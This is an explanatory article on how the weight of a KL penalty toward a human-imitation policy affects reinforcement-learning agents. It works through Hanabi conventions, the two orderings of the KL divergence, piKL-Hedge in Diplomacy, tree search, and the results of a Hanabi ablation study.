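# Regularising reinforcement learning toward human behaviour: why too little makes agents drift from human conventions and too much stops them generalising

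## What are the two hypotheses, and what do their terms mean?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program's actions earn a numerical reward, and an algorithm makes the actions that led to more reward more likely. A program trained this way can become very good at a game and still be a bad partner for a person, because the reward measures the score and not whether anyone else could follow the play. One remedy is to regularise the training toward human behaviour. Developers first train a model to imitate people, using records of what people did. They then run reinforcement learning with a penalty that grows as the program's behaviour moves away from the imitation. Developers have to judge how heavy to make the penalty, and making it too light or too heavy may do harm.

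In *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) trained a series of programs to play the card game Hanabi, varying only the weight of the regularisation penalty. They then offered two hypotheses about the choice of weight. They suggested that "excessively high regularisation weights might prevent the policy to generalise", and that leaving the penalty out could produce "strategies that deviate significantly from human-like conventions".

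The two hypotheses concern opposite extremes of the regularisation weight, λ, so both can be true, and evidence for one is not evidence against the other. This weight sets how heavily training penalises departure from the imitation. In the Hanabi study, λ multiplies the penalty and 1 − λ multiplies the ordinary reinforcement learning objective. The imitation therefore has no further influence on training at λ = 0, and the penalty would be the only influence at λ = 1. Other papers scale λ differently, so a value of 0.1 may be a light penalty in one paper but not in another. Neither hypothesis specifies the value of λ at which problems begin.

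### The rules of Hanabi

Hanabi is a cooperative game for two to five players, who share one score. *The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) proposed it as a test for AI research because success depends on reasoning about what other players believe and intend. The deck has 50 cards in five colours. Each colour has three 1s, two each of the 2s, 3s and 4s, and one 5. The team tries to build one stack per colour, in order from 1 to 5. Players see everyone's cards except their own.

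On each turn a player does one of three things:

- Give a hint. This spends one of the team's eight hint tokens and points out all the cards of one colour, or all the cards of one rank, in a teammate's hand.
- Discard a card, which recovers a token.
- Play a card. If it is the next card that its stack needs, it goes on the stack. If not, the team loses the card and one of its three lives.

Each card on the stacks is worth one point, so the maximum is 25, though some shuffles make that score impossible. Under the published rule, which Dizdarević and colleagues use, a third mistake ends the game with a score of zero. Much of the early research on Hanabi instead gave a failed team credit for the cards it had already played. Bard and colleagues note that the choice may matter little when a program plays with copies of itself but matters a good deal when partners can misread each other. Under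 the zero rule, one late misunderstanding can reduce a score in the twenties to nothing.

By the same authors' count, a team can give at most 29 hints in a game, too few to tell players both the colour and the rank of all 25 cards they want to play. Good teams therefore have to get more out of a hint than its literal content.

### What a hint can mean

Suppose Alice and Bob have just begun a two-player game, each holding five cards. Bob's only red card is his middle one, a red 1, and Alice hints "red". From the literal content of the hint, Bob knows that his middle card is red and his other four are not. Ten cards in the deck are red and three of those are 1s, so if Alice holds no red cards, Bob has a 3 in 10 chance that the card is playable. That is a poor bet with only three lives. But Bob can also consider why Alice used a token on this card. She would have little reason to point it out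 unless he could play it, so he plays it.

Regular players turn such reasoning into explicit agreements. H-Group's *The Beginner's Guide*, written for newcomers to one community of players, distinguishes "play clues", which mean that a card can be played, from "save clues", which mean that it should not be discarded. H-Group's *Save Clues* allows a save clue only for the card "on chop", the oldest card that no hint has touched. Bob's middle card is not on chop, so under these rules Alice's hint can only be a play clue.

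*Intro to Referential Sieve* describes another system that people use, in which the same colour hint instead means the receiver should play the card immediately to the left of the one it touches. Either system can work well if everyone on the team follows it. But if Alice follows H-Group and Bob follows Referential Sieve, Bob plays the neighbouring card, say a white 4, and the team loses a life even though both players followed their own system correctly.

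Such agreements are conventions, which are shared ways of acting, or of interpreting actions, that work because others follow them too. According to *Convention for One* (2026), the dominant tradition in philosophy, which starts with David Lewis's 1969 work, treats conventions as arbitrary patterns of behaviour that solve coordination problems within a group. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) gives the example of driving on the right in the United States. Driving on the left would work equally well if everybody did it.

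In the hypotheses, "human-like conventions" means the conventions found in the human games that Dizdarević and colleagues collected, all from players on one website who follow the H-Group conventions. The researchers point out that these are techniques that players mix and adapt, so the data contain a variety of styles. Even so, a program that played Referential Sieve flawlessly would count as far from human conventions, although a person invented that system.

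### Policies, clones and the reference policy

Suppose a program now plays as Alice. Its policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. A situation is everything the player has observed so far: Bob's cards, the stacks, and the history of hints, plays and discards. Here the policy might assign probability 0.9 to hinting red and 0.1 to discarding. The reward is based on the team's score. If Bob responds to the hint by playing his red 1, the team gains a point, and the learning algorithm makes the hint more likely in similar situations. If Bob misreads it and loses a life, the algorithm tends to make the hint less likely. What the program learns about a hint therefore depends on who plays as Bob during training.

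In self-play, copies of one policy control all the players. Bob's reading of "red" then changes along with Alice's use of it, so the copies can settle on any meaning that earns them points. Bard and colleagues caution that a program's "conventions" are a convenient abstraction. The program has only a policy in which an observer can pick out regularities, not a list of agreements like H-Group's.

Behavioural cloning uses supervised learning, without any reward, to train a policy to predict what people did. For each recorded situation, the correct answer is the action the human player took. If people hinted red in nine out of ten recorded situations like Alice's, the resulting policy, or clone, gives that hint a probability of about 0.9. The method cannot tell a good human move from a bad one. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022) observe in *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning*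 that records of human play often contain mistakes, which reduce the quality of the clone.

The penalty discourages the program from moving away from a fixed policy, called the reference policy or, in many papers, the anchor. Here it is usually a clone. Drift is the growing departure from human behaviour during training. Hu and colleagues train in several rounds and, to prevent drift, use the same clone as the reference in every round. If each round used the previous round's result as its reference, small permitted changes could add up to a large one.

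Clones can also serve as human proxies, which are programs or recordings that stand in for people in tests. Researchers often use proxies because testing with people is slow and expensive. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, use a clone as a proxy in the cooking game Overcooked, alongside tests with real participants. Dizdarević and colleagues build their proxies by cloning followed by regularised reinforcement learning. A high score with a proxy is evidence that an agent works well with that particular model of people, and Dizdarević and colleagues regard play with human participants as the ultimate check on their proxies.

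### Measuring the distance from the reference policy

The penalty needs a measure of how far the policy has moved. The usual one is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. For distributions P and Q over the same actions it is

D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(a) · ln [ P(a) / Q(a) ]

where the sum runs over every action a. In words: for each action, take the logarithm of the ratio between its two probabilities, then average these logarithms using P's probabilities as the weights. The result is zero when the distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

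Let the reference policy hint red with probability 0.9 and discard with probability 0.1, and suppose that training has moved the program's policy to 0.5 for each. Then

D(reference ‖ policy) = 0.9 · ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.53 − 0.16 = 0.37

D(policy ‖ reference) = 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.1) ≈ −0.29 + 0.80 = 0.51

The value depends on the order of the policies, and the order matters more as they move apart. If the program hints red only one time in a hundred, D(reference ‖ policy) rises to 3.82 and D(policy ‖ reference) to 2.22. As the probability of the hint falls toward zero, D(reference ‖ policy) grows without limit, while D(policy ‖ reference) stays below ln 10, about 2.30. Putting the reference first heavily penalises abandoning something people do, while putting the policy first heavily penalises taking up something people almost never do. Dizdarević and colleagues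 put the reference first.

The calculation covers a single situation. During training, the algorithm repeats it for the situations that come up in play, so the penalty directly constrains the policy only in those situations.

### Self-play scores, cross-play scores and private conventions

Write J(A, B) for the average score when policy A takes the first seat and policy B the second. The self-play score of A is J(A, A). Cross-play puts separately trained policies together, and Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, define the cross-play score of a pair as the average over both seatings:

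XP(A, B) = ½ [ J(A, B) + J(B, A) ]

In the standard test, researchers run one training algorithm several times from different random starting points and pair each policy with every other. They then subtract the average cross-play score from the average self-play score. Wolski and colleagues write that a large gap "reveals over-reliance on arbitrary conventions formed during training".

*A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) gives an example that illustrates this reasoning. Two robots that meet head-on can avoid a collision if both swerve right or both swerve left. Each self-play training run settles on one side at random, so robots from the same run never collide, but robots from different runs collide half the time. Lack of skill can't explain these collisions, because every robot avoids them with partners from its own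 run. The cause is the convention each run settled on, which is private in the sense that only copies of one policy share it.

A small gap does not prove that agents follow human conventions. If every run settled on the same side, the gap would vanish, but the robots would still crash into people who swerve the other way. The gap can also reflect a difference in skill, because a strong policy will score less with a weak partner than with itself, whatever conventions the two follow. When one partner is a clone that plays badly with itself, a joint score below the weaker partner's self-play score is better evidence of mismatched conventions.

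### Two senses of "generalise"

The hypothesis about strong penalties doesn't specify what the policy fails to generalise to. Elsewhere in their paper, Dizdarević and colleagues write that clones have difficulty generalising to game states they have not seen, and that self-play can limit a program's ability to generalise to new partners. These are different abilities, and a program can have either without the other.

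Some experiments are designed to separate the effects of new partners from those of new environments. Jha and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, first measure how well programs cooperate with new partners, and then with new partners in new environments. Zhang and colleagues go further in a task where two agents must meet at the same goal. They test all four combinations of familiar or new goal locations and familiar or new partners, so that they can trace a failure to the location, the partner or the two together.

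In Hanabi, the rules stay the same from game to game, so an unfamiliar situation is a history of hints, plays and discards that is rare or absent in the training data. An unlucky shuffle or a new partner can produce one. Hu and colleagues point out that a diverse group of human players may take a program into sequences that were improbable during training, where its actions "can be arbitrarily bad". A test with new partners is therefore partly a test with new situations, whereas a self-play test involves no new partner.

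A strong penalty might damage generalisation to new situations while protecting generalisation to new partners. A clone has few examples of rare positions to learn from, so a policy that stays very close to it may repeat its errors there. Staying close could help with new partners, because anyone who shares the reference policy's conventions should be able to read the program's hints. Anyone weighing the experiments therefore has to sort them by whether they vary the situations or the partners.

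## How does the penalty change what an agent does?

For a single decision, a short calculation gives the exact policy that the penalty favours. It needs one number for each action, the action's value Q: the total reward the agent can expect if it takes that action now and then carries on with its current policy. Suppose for the moment that these values are known and fixed. Without a penalty, the best policy is simply to take the action with the highest Q. With the penalty, the best policy is the one that maximises

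Σ policy(a) · Q(a) − λ · D(policy ‖ reference)

The first term is the average value of the agent's actions. The second is the KL divergence from the reference policy, multiplied by the regularisation weight.

### The best policy under the penalty

Suppose training moves a sliver of probability from action b to action a. Per unit of probability moved, the average value changes by Q(a) − Q(b). The penalty changes by λ times the difference between ln[policy(a)/reference(a)] and ln[policy(b)/reference(b)]. At the best policy no such move brings a net gain, so the quantity

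Q(a) − λ · ln [ policy(a) / reference(a) ]

must be the same for every action. Rearranging gives a formula that Grill and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*, also state:

policy(a) = reference(a) · exp( Q(a)/λ ) / Z

Here Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The formula multiplies the human probability of each action by a factor that grows with the action's value.

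When λ is very large, Q(a)/λ is close to zero for every action, so the factors are almost equal and the policy is almost the same as the reference. When λ is very small, even a slight difference in value makes one factor many times larger than another, and nearly all the probability goes to the action with the highest Q. The reference then matters only for exact ties, because two actions of equal value keep their human proportions however small λ is. At λ = 0, the reference no longer affects even ties.

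For two actions the formula becomes a statement about odds:

policy(a) / policy(b) = [ reference(a) / reference(b) ] · exp( [ Q(a) − Q(b) ] / λ )

### A convention and a mistake

In two example Hanabi positions, the clone gives the usual human action a probability of 0.95 and the only alternative 0.05, or odds of 19 to 1. In the first position, people usually hint red, which is worth 1.00 point on average. The alternative is a hint that only the program's own copies would understand, and it is worth 1.02 points when playing with them. In the second position, the usual human action is a mistake worth 0.2 points, while the alternative is worth 1.0.

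With λ = 0.1, the red hint's odds in the first position are 19 · exp(−0.2), or about 15.6 to 1, so the policy still hints red with a probability of about 0.94. With λ = 0.001, the factor is exp(−20), about two billionths, so the policy almost never hints red. The change gains a fiftieth of a point, but only with the training partner. A person who didn't know the private hint would probably misread it, and the team would do worse than if the agent had hinted red. The hypothesis about missing penalties describes this kind of drift.

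In the second position, λ = 0.1 cuts the probability of the mistake to about 0.006. With λ = 1 the factor is only exp(−0.8), or 0.45, so the agent still makes the mistake with a probability of about 0.90, even though it has correctly learned that the alternative is worth five times as much. If the agent kept mistakes in this way in positions that the clone has rarely seen, that would be the failure to generalise described by the other hypothesis.

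The alternative becomes more likely than the human action once its advantage exceeds λ · ln 19, or about 2.9λ. Any weight between roughly 0.007 and 0.27 therefore keeps the human action more likely in the first position and makes the alternative more likely in the second. Real games may not leave such a wide range of suitable weights. The formula depends on how often people choose an action and how many points it loses, but not on why they choose it. If a useful convention loses half a point with the training partner and an equally common mistake loses a tenth of a point, no value of λ keeps the convention and drops the mistake.

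The Q values also change during training, because they depend on how the partner behaves. In self-play the partner is under the same penalty. If its policy keeps treating "red" as people do, the private hint earns less reward, and its small advantage may never appear. The penalty therefore protects a convention directly, through the human probability in the formula, and indirectly, by keeping the partner's behaviour stable.

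### Putting the reference policy first

The formula above holds when the policy comes first in the KL divergence. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) uses that order in piKL, a planning method tested in Diplomacy. *SPACeR* (Chang, Rangesh and colleagues, 2025) uses the same order to train simulated drivers. The reference comes first in HDR-IPPO, the method of Dizdarević and colleagues, and in spiced self-play, a driving method from *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026).

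The same argument about moving a sliver of probability works for this order. Now the quantity that must be equal across actions is Q(a) + λ · reference(a)/policy(a). Calling the common value α and rearranging gives

policy(a) = λ · reference(a) / ( α − Q(a) )

α is chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1. For the human mistake with λ = 0.1, α is about 1.006, and the mistake keeps a probability of 0.095/0.806, or about 0.12, compared with 0.006 with the policy first.

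The table gives the probability of the usual human action in both positions.

| λ | Convention, policy first | Convention, reference first | Mistake, policy first | Mistake, reference first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| 0.1 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.006 | 0.12 |
| 0.01 | 0.72 | 0.45 | almost 0 | 0.012 |
| 0.001 | almost 0 | 0.047 | almost 0 | 0.001 |

Putting the reference first in the penalty does not always keep the policy closer to people. At λ = 0.01, the convention keeps a probability of 0.45 with the reference first and 0.72 with the policy first. The two orders differ in how quickly an unprofitable human action disappears as λ falls. Its probability shrinks exponentially with the policy first but only roughly in proportion to λ with the reference first, so some of both the conventions and the mistakes survive.

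The orders differ most over actions that people never take. Suppose people always make the mistake in the second position, so the reference gives the better action a probability of zero. With the policy first, any use of that action makes the penalty infinite, so the agent repeats the mistake at every positive λ. With the reference first, the penalty depends only on how much probability the agent takes away from the human action. At λ = 0.1, the best policy makes the mistake one time in eight and takes the better action otherwise. In practice, a neural network seldom outputs an exact zero, so the policy-first penalty is large but finite. If the reference takes an action once in a thousand times, that action's value must exceed the usual action's by about 6.9λ before the agent takes it more often.

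Jacob and colleagues put the policy first because it made the theory and the programming easier, and they say the exact form has not been critical for their uses. The example suggests that the order would matter for mistakes. At λ = 0.1, the two orders give similar results for the near-tie, but one leaves twenty times as much probability on the mistake as the other.

### piKL-Hedge: the same trade-off with several players

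So far we have treated Q as known, but it can't be known in advance in Diplomacy, where seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe. They write their orders in secret and reveal them together. Researchers often study the "no-press" version, in which players may not exchange messages. The value of an order depends on what the other six players order at the same time, so a planner has to estimate the values and the other players' policies together.

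piKL-Hedge does this by playing the current turn against itself many times. It adapts Hedge, an older algorithm that gives more probability to actions that would have done well against the opponents' earlier choices. In the Diplomacy experiments of Jacob and colleagues, a clone first proposes up to 30 likely actions for each player, and a second network, trained to predict final scores, rates the result of any combination of them. The algorithm then repeats three steps:

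1. For each player, compute a policy from the average reward that each action would have earned so far and from the reference policy.
2. Draw one action for every player from these policies.
3. For each player, work out what every candidate action would have earned against the actions just drawn for the others, and update the averages.

After 512 rounds in the main experiments, the agent averages its policies over all the rounds and draws its real move from the result.

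Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, write the rule for the first step as

policy at round t (a) ∝ exp{ [ Q(a) + λ · ln reference(a) ] / ( κ + λ ) }

where ∝ means "in proportion to", Q(a) is the average reward from the earlier rounds, and κ is a temperature that shrinks toward zero as the rounds go by. Early on, the averages rest on a handful of draws, and a high κ keeps the policy spread out. As κ vanishes, the rule turns into reference(a) · exp(Q(a)/λ), the formula for a single decision. With λ = 0 it is ordinary Hedge.

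The reference policy is the only part of the rule that reflects human behaviour. If it gives every action the same probability, the term ln reference(a) is the same for every action and cancels. The players' policies then approach what economists call a quantal response equilibrium, in which everyone makes errors, but makes serious ones less often than minor ones. Such a penalty makes an agent's play more random without bringing it closer to human conventions.

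Jacob and colleagues prove two theorems about the averaged policy. One applies to games with any number of players, whether their interests agree or conflict. After T rounds,

D(average policy ‖ reference) ≤ (1/λ) · ( R/T + D )

The D standing alone in this formula is the size of the range of the rewards. R is the player's regret, which is how much less it earned over the T rounds, penalties included, than the best fixed policy in hindsight would have. Average regret, R/T, tends to zero, so in the long run the divergence is at most D/λ.

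Doubling λ halves this limit, but the limit is loose at the weights used in practice. Diplomacy scores lie between 0 and 1, so at λ = 0.1 the theorem allows a divergence of 10. A policy could stay within that limit while always choosing an action that the reference takes once in 22,000 times. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that a Diplomacy agent with λ = 0.1 or less will play like people, so its similarity to them has to be measured.

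The other theorem covers only two-player zero-sum games, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. If both players use the algorithm, their average policies converge to an approximate Nash equilibrium of the original game, a pair of policies from which neither side can gain much by changing alone. The possible gain is at most λ · β, where β is ln(1/reference(a)) for the action with the lowest probability under the reference. In the worked example β would be ln 20, or about 3, so the limit is 0.3 at λ = 0.1 and 0.003 at λ = 0.001. A strong penalty can therefore leave a player open to exploitation, especially if the reference gives some action a probability near zero.

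This guarantee of good play applies only to two-player zero-sum games, so it doesn't cover seven-player Diplomacy or cooperative Hanabi. Both theorems also treat a single round of simultaneous choices. A full game of Diplomacy has many such rounds, and the agent uses a network's estimates in place of the later ones. Bakhtin and colleagues later tightened the analysis of regret. Their bound no longer restricts the size of the algorithm's steps, remains useful when λ is tiny, and also covers a version of the method that draws λ at random from a distribution. None of these results concerns how well the agent plays with people, because human players appear in the mathematics only through the reference policy.

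### Tree search contains a hidden penalty

Chess and Go programs such as AlphaZero plan by Monte Carlo tree search, which explores many possible continuations from the current position. At each position along the way the search follows the move with the highest score, where the score is

Q(a) + c · prior(a) · √N / ( 1 + n(a) )

N counts how often the search has passed through this position, and n(a) counts how often it tried move a there. The prior is a policy from a neural network, and the developer sets the constant c. The first term favours moves that have turned out well, and the second favours moves that have a high prior probability and that the search has seldom tried. After the search, the program chooses which move to play according to how often the search tried each one.

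No KL divergence appears in this procedure. Yet Grill and colleagues proved that the shares of visits approximate the best policy under a penalty with the reference first, the prior serving as the reference and the weight being

λ = c · √N / ( |A| + N )

where |A| is the number of legal moves. The reason is that every visit to a move lowers the second term of its score. The search keeps visiting whichever move scores highest, so the scores draw level. Once they are equal, Q(a) + λ · prior(a)/share(a) is the same for every move, which is exactly the condition that produced λ · reference(a)/(α − Q(a)). *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies* (2026) describes the exact solution in the same way, as the policy that forces all the scores to be equal.

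KL divergence is not essential to the argument. *Variance-Aware Prior-Based Tree Policies for Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2025) recounts that another common search rule, when given a prior, corresponds to a penalty on the Hellinger distance instead.

A longer search weakens the penalty, because its weight λ falls roughly as 1/√N. With two legal moves and c = 2, λ is about 0.27 after 50 visits and 0.028 after 5,000. This makes sense for a program designed only to win, because the prior is a first guess that should matter less as evidence accumulates. Jacob and colleagues print the objective with a plus sign before the KL term, and in one place they give a weight that grows with √N. The original result has a minus sign and a shrinking weight, so the term is a penalty there, as it is elsewhere.

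In a short search, the visit shares match the formula only approximately. If the exact solution stayed fixed while the search ran, no move's share of the visits would differ from it by more than (|A| − 1)/(|A| + N). With |A| = 2 moves and N = 50 visits, this bound is about 0.02. In Go, where a position can have 362 legal moves, the bound for 50 visits is 0.88, which guarantees almost nothing.

This hidden penalty keeps an agent close to human behaviour only if the prior is based on human behaviour. AlphaZero trains its network to reproduce the results of its own searches, so its prior changes as the program learns. Jacob and colleagues instead use a fixed clone of human play, so c controls how humanlike the agent is. The agent reproduces the clone when c is very large and picks the action with the highest Q when c is near zero. In chess and Go, agents with intermediate values of c played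 better than the clone and predicted human moves more accurately.

### Why starting from a human policy is not enough

Starting reinforcement learning from the clone without a penalty would be simpler, but the policy would tend to drift away from the clone. In the Hanabi position with the red hint, the policy would start with a 0.95 probability of taking the human action, and the private hint would be worth 0.02 more. Each update would tend to shift a little probability toward the private hint, and nothing in the objective would oppose the shift. A penalty pulls the policy back toward the clone, more strongly the further it moves away. At λ = 0.1, this pull balances the advantage of the private hint when the human action has a probability of 0.94.

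The starting point can still affect the outcome, because it influences which of several good solutions training finds first. Bakhtin and colleagues report that an earlier Diplomacy agent did better with human-like players when its training began from a human policy than when it began from scratch. They also found that such training still ended in policies that deviated from equilibria compatible with human play. The Hanabi run of Dizdarević and colleagues with λ = 0 tests the same approach because, like all their runs, it began from the clone. By the end, its policy agreed with about a third of the human moves in a held-out set, compared with two thirds for the clone. In spiced self-play, Cornelisse and colleagues instead start from an untrained network and apply the penalty throughout.

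Some standard algorithms, called trust-region methods, already contain a different kind of KL penalty. Grill and colleagues explain that these methods penalise the distance between one version of the policy and the next, so they do not prevent gradual drift.

In spiced self-play, the penalty applies in the states that the agent itself visits. When training reaches positions that aren't in the human records, the program uses the clone's prediction there and penalises the agent for departing from it, so the agent can't avoid the penalty by leading play away from those records. Training the agent to keep predicting the recorded human moves would directly constrain it only in the positions that people reached.

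The penalty pulls the agent toward the clone's bad predictions as strongly as toward its good ones, even in states that no recording contains. Chang and colleagues argue that their reference, a large model of traffic, generalises beyond the recorded journeys and so can guide the agent in these states. How well it generalises depends on the model, and a larger λ makes the model's errors affect the agent more.

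### Why λ does not carry over between papers

The formulas contain λ only in combination with Q, so the effect of a given λ depends on the units of reward. Suppose the developers of the Hanabi agent divide all scores by 25, so that a perfect game is worth 1. The game is unchanged, but the human mistake now lowers Q by 0.032 instead of 0.8. At λ = 0.1, the policy makes that mistake with a probability of 0.93, up from 0.006. To restore the old behaviour, the developers would have to divide λ by 25 as well.

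The methods also differ in how the weight enters the objective:

| Method | First in the KL divergence | Weight | Rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| piKL-Hedge, Jacob and colleagues | policy | λ from 0.00001 to 0.1 | Diplomacy score, 0 to 1 |
| SPACeR, Chang and colleagues | policy | β, plus a second weight α | −0.75 for a collision or leaving the road, plus an adjustable reward for reaching the goal |
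| HDR-IPPO, Dizdarević and colleagues | reference | λ from 0 to 0.7, with 1 − λ on the ordinary objective | based on the Hanabi score, up to 25 |
| Spiced self-play, Cornelisse and colleagues | reference | λ = 0.075 | +1 for reaching the goal, −1 for a collision or leaving the road |
| Tree search, Grill and colleagues | reference | falls as the search goes on | +1 for a win and −1 for a loss in chess and Go |

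HDR-IPPO weights the ordinary objective by 1 − λ, so the penalty's relative strength is λ/(1 − λ). This ratio is 0.15 at λ = 0.13 but 2.3 at λ = 0.7, so the penalty at the top of that range is heavier than it looks from λ alone.

SPACeR pulls the agent toward human driving with two terms: a KL penalty weighted by β, and a reward equal to α times the logarithm of the probability that the reference gives to the action taken. Because the second term is a reward, it also counts toward the decisions that led up to that action, so training discourages manoeuvres that would later force the car into something people rarely do. β alone is therefore a poor measure of the total pull toward human driving.

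The closed-form solutions describe the best policy for a fixed set of values. Reinforcement learning approaches such a policy through many small, noisy updates, often with further terms in the objective, such as the bonus for randomness that Cornelisse and colleagues include. The formulas show the direction in which λ shifts the policy and why both extremes can do harm, but they can't be used to convert one paper's weight into another's. Comparing different settings of λ is informative within a single study, but across studies it is safer to compare what the trained policies do, such as how many held-out human moves they predict.

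## What did the Hanabi experiment that prompted the hypotheses find?

Dizdarević and colleagues proposed the two hypotheses in an appendix on an ablation study, which weakens or removes one part of a method to see what it contributes. They trained eight Hanabi agents that differed only in λ. The agents with no penalty and with the heaviest penalty had the lowest self-play scores, which fits the idea that both extremes do harm. But these two agents failed in different ways, and a low self-play score alone doesn't show that an agent has lost human conventions.

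### How the researchers trained the agents

The training method is HDR-IPPO, short for human-data-regularised independent proximal policy optimisation. Proximal policy optimisation, or PPO, is a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. After each batch of games it makes actions that turned out better than expected more likely and the others less likely. A limit removes the incentive to change any action's probability by more than about 20 per cent in one round of updates. "Independent" means that each player learns from its own observations and treats its teammates as part of the environment. HDR-IPPO adds the penalty, so training minimises

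loss = (1 − λ) · IPPO loss + λ · D(clone ‖ policy)

The researchers first trained a new clone, a neural network with a memory, so its predictions can depend on the whole history of a game. They shuffled the five colours at random to get more use out of the same human games. After each pass through the data, the clone played 5,000 games with itself, and the researchers kept the version with the highest average score as the reference policy. This may not be the version that best predicted human moves.

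Every agent started as a copy of this clone and trained for 20 billion time steps in two-player Hanabi. The researchers did not extend the experiment to three players because training would have taken too long.

### Results at each weight

Each agent played 5,000 games with itself. It also predicted moves from human games kept out of training. In the table, accuracy is the share of these moves that matched the action the policy rated most likely. The prediction loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the policy gave to the person's move, so lower is better.

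| λ | Perfect games | Zero-score games | Lowest score | Accuracy on human moves | Prediction loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 143 | 0 | 13 | 0.327 | 7.385 |
| 0.01 | 247 | 0 | 14 | 0.433 | 1.369 |
| 0.08 | 1,351 | 0 | 14 | 0.571 | 0.725 |
| 0.13 | 1,599 | 0 | 13 | 0.605 | 0.628 |
| 0.20 | 1,821 | 0 | 15 | 0.634 | 0.548 |
| 0.30 | 1,564 | 3 | 0 | 0.656 | 0.495 |
| 0.50 | 1,280 | 21 | 0 | 0.663 | 0.481 |
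| 0.70 | 1,166 | 113 | 0 | 0.668 | 0.469 |
| Clone | – | – | – | 0.674 | 0.468 |

The clone averaged 19.53 points in self-play, and all eight agents did better. The highest average was 23.42, at λ = 0.13. The lowest was at λ = 0.70, and the unregularised agent had the second lowest. The best weight depends on the measure, since λ = 0.20 gave more perfect games and a higher minimum score than λ = 0.13.

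Accuracy in matching human moves rose with every increase in λ, but self-play performance did not. At λ = 0.13, the agent's accuracy was about 7 percentage points lower than the clone's, but it scored almost 4 points more per game. Agents that stayed closer to the clone improved on the clone's score by less.

### Occasional collapse under a heavy penalty

The unregularised agent's worst game earned 13 points, but it played perfectly in only 143 games, less than 3 per cent of the total. The agent regularised at λ = 0.70 played perfectly eight times as often but scored zero in 113 games. If those games would otherwise have earned about 23 points each, the zeros lowered its average score by about half a point.

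The collapses were probably left over from the clone's own weakness. Dizdarević and colleagues do not report how often this clone scored zero, but they do for two other two-player clones with similar averages (about 19.6 and 19.0, compared with 19.53). Those clones scored zero in 11.4 and 17.7 per cent of their games. In the rest they averaged about 22 and 23 points, nearly as high as the average of 23.09 in the human records.

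The lowest score in the 101,096 two-player human games is 1, so a clone trained on them has no example of a team losing its last life. An agent that stays close to the clone in the positions before such a loss would repeat some of the clone's errors, as the hypothesis about strong penalties suggests. The researchers do not report which positions led to the 113 zero scores, so this explanation is an inference from the clone's behaviour. It also covers only unfamiliar situations, not unfamiliar partners.

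Training at λ = 0.70 did not prevent every collapse, but if this clone collapsed about as often as the other two, training removed roughly four-fifths of the collapses or more. Accuracy on human moves barely changed, from 0.674 to 0.668. The held-out positions come from games that people played successfully, so they are unlikely to show an improvement in the positions where the clone fails.

Slow learning may also have contributed to the low score. At λ = 0.70 the factor 1 − λ in the loss formula cuts the IPPO loss to 30 per cent of its usual size, so the reward signal shrinks while the penalty grows. The smaller reward signal does not change the best policy, which depends only on the ratio of the two weights, but it could slow learning, and an agent that had not finished learning would also score badly. The effect is probably small. The researchers used Adam, an optimiser that scales each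 update by the recent size of the gradients, which cancels most changes in overall scale. Also, at the heavier weights the divergence from the clone fell during training after a brief initial rise, whereas slow learners would more likely still have been moving away from the clone.

### Playing with the clone

Self-play can't show whether an agent follows human conventions, so the researchers also paired every agent with the clone and with every other agent, and ran 25,000 games for each seating.

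All agents except those at λ = 0 and λ = 0.01 scored higher with the clone than the clone scores with itself. Those two were better than the clone in self-play, but their scores fell substantially when they played with it, which suggests mismatched conventions. A lack of skill is unlikely to explain the drop, because the agent at λ = 0.70 was weaker than the unregularised agent in self-play and still worked well with the clone.

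Pairings between agents followed the same pattern. The unregularised agent did worse the more heavily its partner had been regularised. Agents with heavier penalties worked well together, and some pairs scored more than the weaker partner did with a copy of itself.

The unregularised agent's predictions of human moves also show how far it had drifted. Its accuracy was about half the clone's, but its prediction loss was almost 16 times as high. A loss that large means the agent assigned a probability close to zero to many of the moves people made. At λ = 0.01 the loss fell by more than four-fifths, while accuracy rose only from 0.327 to 0.433. This fits a penalty with the reference first, because even a light one can stop an agent from ruling out human moves without making it prefer them.

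Coordination with the clone returned somewhere between λ = 0.01 and λ = 0.08. The researchers tested no weight inside that interval, over which the relative strength of the penalty, λ/(1 − λ), increases almost ninefold. The threshold may also depend on the length of training. Divergence from the clone was far higher at λ = 0 and λ = 0.01 than at the other six weights. Among those six, it rose during training at the lower weights and fell at the higher ones, so an agent that still works with the clone after 20 billion steps might stop doing so later. Dizdarević and colleagues conclude that long training requires a sufficiently large weight.

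These results are good evidence that the agents at λ = 0 and λ = 0.01 stopped following the clone's conventions. They are weaker evidence about how the agents would play with people, because the partner in the main test is the clone, which is also the reference policy. The penalty trains an agent to match the clone's action probabilities, so a good score with the clone mostly confirms that the penalty worked. The other partners aren't independent of the clone either, since all eight agents began as copies of it.

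An unfamiliar hint may also take the clone into a position absent from the human records, where it plays badly for reasons unrelated to the hint's meaning. A person in the same position could stop to think, or notice that their partner was using a different system. A low joint score could therefore result from either a misunderstood hint or an unfamiliar position.

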